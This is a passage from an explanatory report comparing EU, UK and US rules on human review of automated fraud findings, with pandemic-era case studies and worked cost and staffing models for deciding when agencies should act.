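The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, separately requires that a person make any decision to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who finds work through an app. The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform must send a reasoned reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the platform's software must have the training and authority to override it.

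The directive improves on Article 22 because a worker does not first have to prove that software made the decision alone. But it covers platform workers, not benefit claimants or taxpayers, and it does not state what evidence would prove fraud. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law, so a driver's rights also depend on whether her country has done so.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

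The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its output, remain alert to automation bias and override the result. The organization using the system must ensure they have the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed rules will apply to the category that includes benefits from December 2, 2027. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections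 contain the oversight duties.

The act's right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter, entitles a person to learn what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them, and the main elements of that decision. Unlike the right in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, it applies even when software did not decide alone. Whether anyone can use it before December 2027 is debatable, because the EU postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

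Even when all of this applies, it may do little about default findings. The act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt's averaging was simple division. An agency could therefore avoid the oversight duties by using a cruder method. For private companies, the act also exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the high-risk category for credit scoring.

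### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which apply to decisions from February 5, 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. A careful official who hears an appeal months later may correct an automated decision, but her review does not count as involvement in taking it.

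*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published for consultation in March. The ICO's separate page on meaningful human involvement describes an employer that uses software to score job applicants. A manager considers the successful applicant's score, profile and answers. Another applicant is rejected because of a low score, "by the click of a human hiring manager". The ICO treats only the first decision as having meaningful human involvement, so an organization cannot assume that everyone in the same process received the same kind of review.

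The example fits HMRC's child benefit checks of 2025 well. By the ICO's reasoning, an employee who ended a family's payments only because a month had passed without a reply would not be meaningfully involved in the decision. The new law does not apply to those decisions, but it would apply if HMRC handled cases the same way today.

Failing this test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. Most automated decisions are lawful in Britain if the organization has a legal basis for using the data, tells people about the decision, lets them make representations, offers human intervention and allows them to contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, as a disability benefit case might. For other fraud findings, an agency could therefore let software issue the decision and assign a person only when a claimant objects, unless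 benefits law requires otherwise.

Organizations seem unsure what "meaningful human involvement" means in practice. In an assessment of its draft guidance, the ICO (2026) found evidence that they were applying the standard inconsistently. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### A reviewer who applies the default

Suppose an examiner receives Nora Beck's file. It contains a quarterly wage total, her reports of no earnings and a record that she did not answer a letter. In its manual, the agency tells examiners to record fraud when nobody replies. The examiner does so within a minute and adds her name.

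If a law requires only that a person make the decision, the examiner has complied. She probably has not complied if the law requires her to have judged Beck's intent or to have been able to reach a different result. The federal unemployment guidance would not allow her decision, because neither the quarterly total nor Beck's silence can establish an overpayment. The table applies each rule to her, or to someone doing the same job for a tax office or platform.

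| Rule | Trigger | Reviewer's duty | Timing | Main gap | Would it stop her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment guidance | Any fraud finding | Investigate and judge credibility and intent | Before the finding | Does not forbid staff to use logic trees | Yes, because the evidence is insufficient |
| Michigan statute | Any unemployment fraud finding | Examine the facts and independently determine intent | Before the finding | No duty to record reasons | Yes, if someone can show that she only followed the manual |
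| US tax regulation | A challenge that an employee considers | Approve the penalty in writing | Before the notice of deficiency, or before the IRS imposes the penalty if there is none | No reviewer if the taxpayer is silent | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision by software alone, or with token review | Have real influence on the result | Before the decision, or on request under some exceptions | National law can authorize automation | Probably, unless such a law applies |
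| Platform Work Directive | Restriction or closure of a worker's account | Take the decision and give reasons | Before the decision, with review on request | Sets no standard of proof for fraud | Not reliably, though written reasons would expose the default |
| AI Act | Use of a high-risk AI system | Understand the output and be able to override it | During use, from December 2027 | Does not cover simple rules written by people | No, if the software only applies such rules |
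| UK data protection law | A significant decision without meaningful involvement | Reconsider the case | After the decision, on request | Allows most automated decisions | No, but Beck could demand a proper review |

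## What it costs to wait for a human decision

While an examiner phones employers and reads payslips, someone with a stolen identity may keep collecting benefits, or an honest claimant may go without them. Opponents of prior human review argue that these delays and the staff's wages outweigh the mistakes the review prevents.

### Pandemic unemployment fraud

The pandemic is the best example of what a slow response to fraud can cost. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that $100 billion to $135 billion of US unemployment benefits went to fraudulent claims from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of the total paid.

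GAO reviewed a sample of payments, matched them with other federal databases and extrapolated the results to the whole country. It counted a payment as fraudulent only if the beneficiary was dead or there were several signs of fraud, according to The Washington Times (2023). The Department of Labor thought the estimate was probably too high and called it a measure of "fraud risk". That description is fair, because states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments by March 2023. But the states' figure is probably far too low, since some of them lacked the staff or computer systems to establish and report fraud.

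The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* distinguishes identity fraud, in which someone claims in another person's name, from eligibility fraud, in which a real claimant misreports their circumstances. Software can help detect identity fraud by comparing an identity document with official records, or by finding that one email address is connected to more than 2,000 other payments, as GAO found in its sample. Neither check would help an agency decide whether Nora Beck lied about her wages. Intent is also much easier to establish in identity fraud, because a person who files claims in strangers' names is very unlikely to do so by mistake.

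Much of the pandemic loss came from Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary program for self-employed people and others who could not get ordinary benefits. AEI, a Washington think tank, put fraud in that program at $51 billion to $86 billion, compared with $49 billion in all the others. For the first nine months, applicants certified their own work history and eligibility. According to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, only 35% of the states that answered a survey were checking government-issued identity documents in April 2020, a share that later peaked at 85%. This strongly supports checking identity before paying. Automatic fraud findings come after the money has gone, so the same evidence does little to justify them.

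Flags for identity fraud also catch many other people. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025) follows up 181 claimants whose Social Security numbers appeared on claims in more than one state. States had paid them $1.6 million and confirmed 25% of it as fraudulent. Only 13% of the confirmed fraud went to people classed as claiming in several states, and most of it involved other schemes, including identity fraud. A companion audit from the same office, with the same short title, *COVID-19* (2025), covers 168 claimants with suspicious email accounts. States confirmed that 14% of the money paid to these claimants was fraudulent. The auditors did not choose the claimants in either audit at random or check the states' decisions, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how accurate the flags were.

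### California's suspended claims

In December 2020 California's Employment Development Department hired a consultant to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million. The department stopped paying them without warning, many on New Year's Eve, and told people to verify their identity online or lose their accounts. The California Legislative Analyst's Office reported in *Improving California’s Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that 600,000 of the flagged claims were legitimate, and that those claimants went several weeks without benefits.

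Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives department figures from February 2021 that show how misleading an early count can be. About 409,000 people had verified their identity by then, 454,000 had never opened the email asking them to, and another 71,000 had given up or failed. The department knew or suspected fraud in 67,000 claims. Legitimate claims eventually reached 600,000, so finding fraud against everyone who had not verified by February would have been wrong in roughly 190,000 cases.

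California's average benefit was about $330 a week. If each of the 600,000 legitimate claimants was owed that much and waited four weeks, the state held back about $790 million. The Legislative Analyst would have given claimants 30 days' notice before stopping their payments. If the other 500,000 claims were all false and still being paid, the state would have lost about $710 million in those 30 days. The actual loss would have been smaller because many people had already used up their benefits. An impostor also keeps the money, while the state can still pay a legitimate claimant later, though perhaps not before her rent is due.

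Human review was part of California's problem. The department sent about 40% of applications to staff for manual processing, often over something as small as a middle initial, but did not have enough staff for the work. By September 2020 it had 1.6 million claims more than three weeks late, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2021). A team appointed by the governor recommended identity-checking software to reduce the manual work, which was sensible because comparing a name with a driver's license requires little judgment.

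The department also disqualified 3.4 million claims during the pandemic because people had not answered requests for information, while each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 people (6%) appealed, and 78% of them won. These disqualifications were not fraud determinations, but the department's estimate of $1.3 billion of fraud in the state's regular program included people who had not confirmed their identity when asked. The Legislative Analyst thought the true figure might be as low as $100 million.

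### Social Security's three-day hold

On April 14, 2025, the Social Security Administration (2025), which pays American retirement and disability benefits, began new anti-fraud checks on telephone claims. It expected to flag about 70,000 of 4.5 million telephone claims a year, according to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025). People with flagged claims had to prove their identity in person.

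The agency held retirement, survivors' and some other claims for three days to run the software. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that the software flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims and found two that were very likely to be fraudulent. The checks slowed retirement claim processing by 25%, and an internal document described a "degradation of public service". The agency dropped the hold in May. Automated checks can cause delays too, although this one may have deterred some fraud that these figures do not capture.

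The agency was more positive about a separate check on telephone requests to change bank details. It said that up to 72% of people with flagged requests had not tried again, and took this as a strong sign that many of the requests were not legitimate. Nextgov/FCW pointed out that some may have been real customers who gave up. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, instead treated complaints as a sign of fraud. Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that if the government stopped payments, "whoever screams is the one stealing". If both inferences were accepted, anyone who lost a payment would be suspected of fraud, whether or not they complained.

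### Minnesota's reviews in 2026

Minnesota has published results from a large anti-fraud exercise in 2026, though it covered businesses rather than benefit claimants. The federal government had threatened to withhold $2 billion from the state's Medicaid program, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. In response, the state re-examined about 5,600 providers of services it considered high-risk. Over five months, staff made unannounced visits, sent each provider at least three written notices and made more than 6,500 follow-up calls.

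By June the state had removed 3,411 providers from the program, mostly for incomplete paperwork, missing documents or failed site visits. It referred 59 of them, or 1.7%, to its inspector general, according to the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (2026). By October 30, about half of those removed had met the requirements and returned. Another 852 were still appealing, and 709 could no longer appeal.

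The department says that removal was not a finding of fraud, and objects that federal officials presented it as one. The distinction is correct, because a provider can be removed for a missing insurance certificate without having deceived anyone. The department also has an interest in making the distinction, because federal Medicaid funding is at stake. KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026) reports that the federal government has paused $549.7 million of the state's funding, most of which the state is contesting.

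Minnesota also began checking claims from these providers before paying them, which gives a rare measure of how long human review takes. A contractor's software spends about five days looking for suspicious claims, and staff then take about five more to examine each flagged claim, according to Connolly (2026), in *House Human Services Committee Hearing*. Some can take up to 90 days. The state delayed every provider's payments by two weeks, including payments for claims that nobody needed to examine. KFGO reported that the initial delay interrupted payrolls and left some patients without care. In the first two-week cycle, the state denied just over 70 of about 100,000 claims, none of them for fraud.

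### How sure an agency should be

An agency can decide whether to act by comparing the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *W* the cost of a wrong finding and *M* the cost of a missed fraud. The expected cost of finding fraud is (1 − *p*) × *W*, and the expected cost of not finding it is *p* × *M*. Finding fraud is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

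If a wrong finding of fraud does four times as much harm as a missed fraud, the threshold for finding fraud is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. If the two do equal harm, it is 50%, which matches the "more likely than not" standard of proof.

The threshold depends on what the agency is about to do. Suppose a claimant receives $300 a week and may have been overpaid $2,000. The costs below are invented.

| Action | What has to be probable | Cost if wrong | Cost of failing to act | Threshold |
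|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause payments for two weeks | She is not entitled to them | $150 in late fees and worry | $600 in further payments | 20% |
| Demand $2,000 back | She was overpaid | $3,000, including the effort of disputing it | $2,000 | 60% |
| Add an $8,000 fraud penalty | She lied | $8,000 | $2,000 in lost deterrence | 80% |

Overpayment and fraud have different probabilities as well as different thresholds for action. If there is a 70% chance that the agency overpaid a claimant, and half of such overpayments involve a lie, the chance that she lied is only 35%. The agency could pause her payments and demand the money back, but it could not justify the penalty for fraud.

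In California, at most 45% of the flagged claims were false, even if everyone who failed to verify was an impostor. With the costs in the table, a rate of 45% would justify a two-week pause but not a debt or a penalty. An eight-week pause would save the agency $2,400 on a false claim, but a legitimate claimant might lose $3,000 by falling behind on her rent, so the pause would be justified only if at least 56% of flagged claims were false.

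Social Security's hold fails the test by a wide margin. There were two likely frauds in 110,000 claims. Assuming each would have cost $20,000, the hold was worthwhile only if it cost each honest claimant less than about 36 cents. Deterrence would raise that figure, but the deterrent effect would have to be very large to justify delaying everyone.

The rule is only as good as the loss estimates an agency puts into it. An agency that counts its own losses and ignores the claimant's will get a threshold close to zero. The rule also doesn't replace evidence about the particular person, even when most people with the same mismatch have lied.

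### A staffing budget

Whether an agency can afford human review depends largely on which cases it reviews. Suppose an agency flags 60,000 cases a year. The claimant does not reply in 24,000 of them, and the records in 6,000 contain enough evidence of a lie for the agency to propose a penalty. Each year, an examiner costs $100,000 and has 1,500 hours for casework.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Minutes per case | Hours | Examiners | Annual cost |
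|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged case | 60,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 20 | $2 million |
| Cases with no reply | 24,000 | 45 | 18,000 | 12 | $1.2 million |
| Proposed fraud penalties | 6,000 | 90 | 9,000 | 6 | $600,000 |

Cases in which the claimant has not responded take longer than average because the examiner has to try to reach the claimant. Penalty cases take longest because the examiner has to weigh evidence of intent and write down her reasons.

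Reviewing every case gives the most protection, but the examiner has only half an hour for each and spends much of it on mismatches that software could resolve from payroll records. Reviewing only the cases where the person did not reply would have helped Patti Jo Cahoo, but it would miss people who ticked an incriminating answer or confirmed a pre-filled figure. Reviewing proposed penalties covers every accusation of fraud, however it arose, at less than a third of the cost of reviewing everything. It would not correct wrong debts, though, so an agency that chose it would need other safeguards against a scheme like Robodebt.

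If each wrong penalty costs $8,000, the six examiners would pay for themselves by preventing 75 a year, or about one for every 80 cases they review. They should be able to do that if they have the evidence and the freedom to disagree, which many reviewers lack.

The saving disappears if the agency treats a failure to respond as fraud. All 24,000 cases without a response would then carry a proposed penalty. Reviewing just those cases for 90 minutes each would take 24 examiners and cost $2.4 million, more than a shorter review of every flagged case. If an agency with a rule like Michigan's could not afford human review, the rule would be the main reason.

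A sudden rise in claims is a more serious problem. If proposed penalties tripled to 18,000 in a recession, the six examiners would finish the year 12,000 cases behind, which is two years' work. Hiring takes time, and new staff may lack the necessary skills, as HMRC found when it had to drop its payroll check. Minnesota has funding for more than 400 new anti-fraud positions but expects to take two years to fill them.

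Delaying a fraud penalty is much safer than delaying a payment. In a surge, an agency could use software to check identities, briefly pause the most suspicious claims and have examiners review those first. Delay makes it harder for claimants to find old payslips and remember what they reported, so the agency should ask for their evidence early, even if it decides later. Automated decisions can also be slow. After Cahoo missed a ten-day deadline, Michigan's software took more than a year to determine that she had committed fraud.
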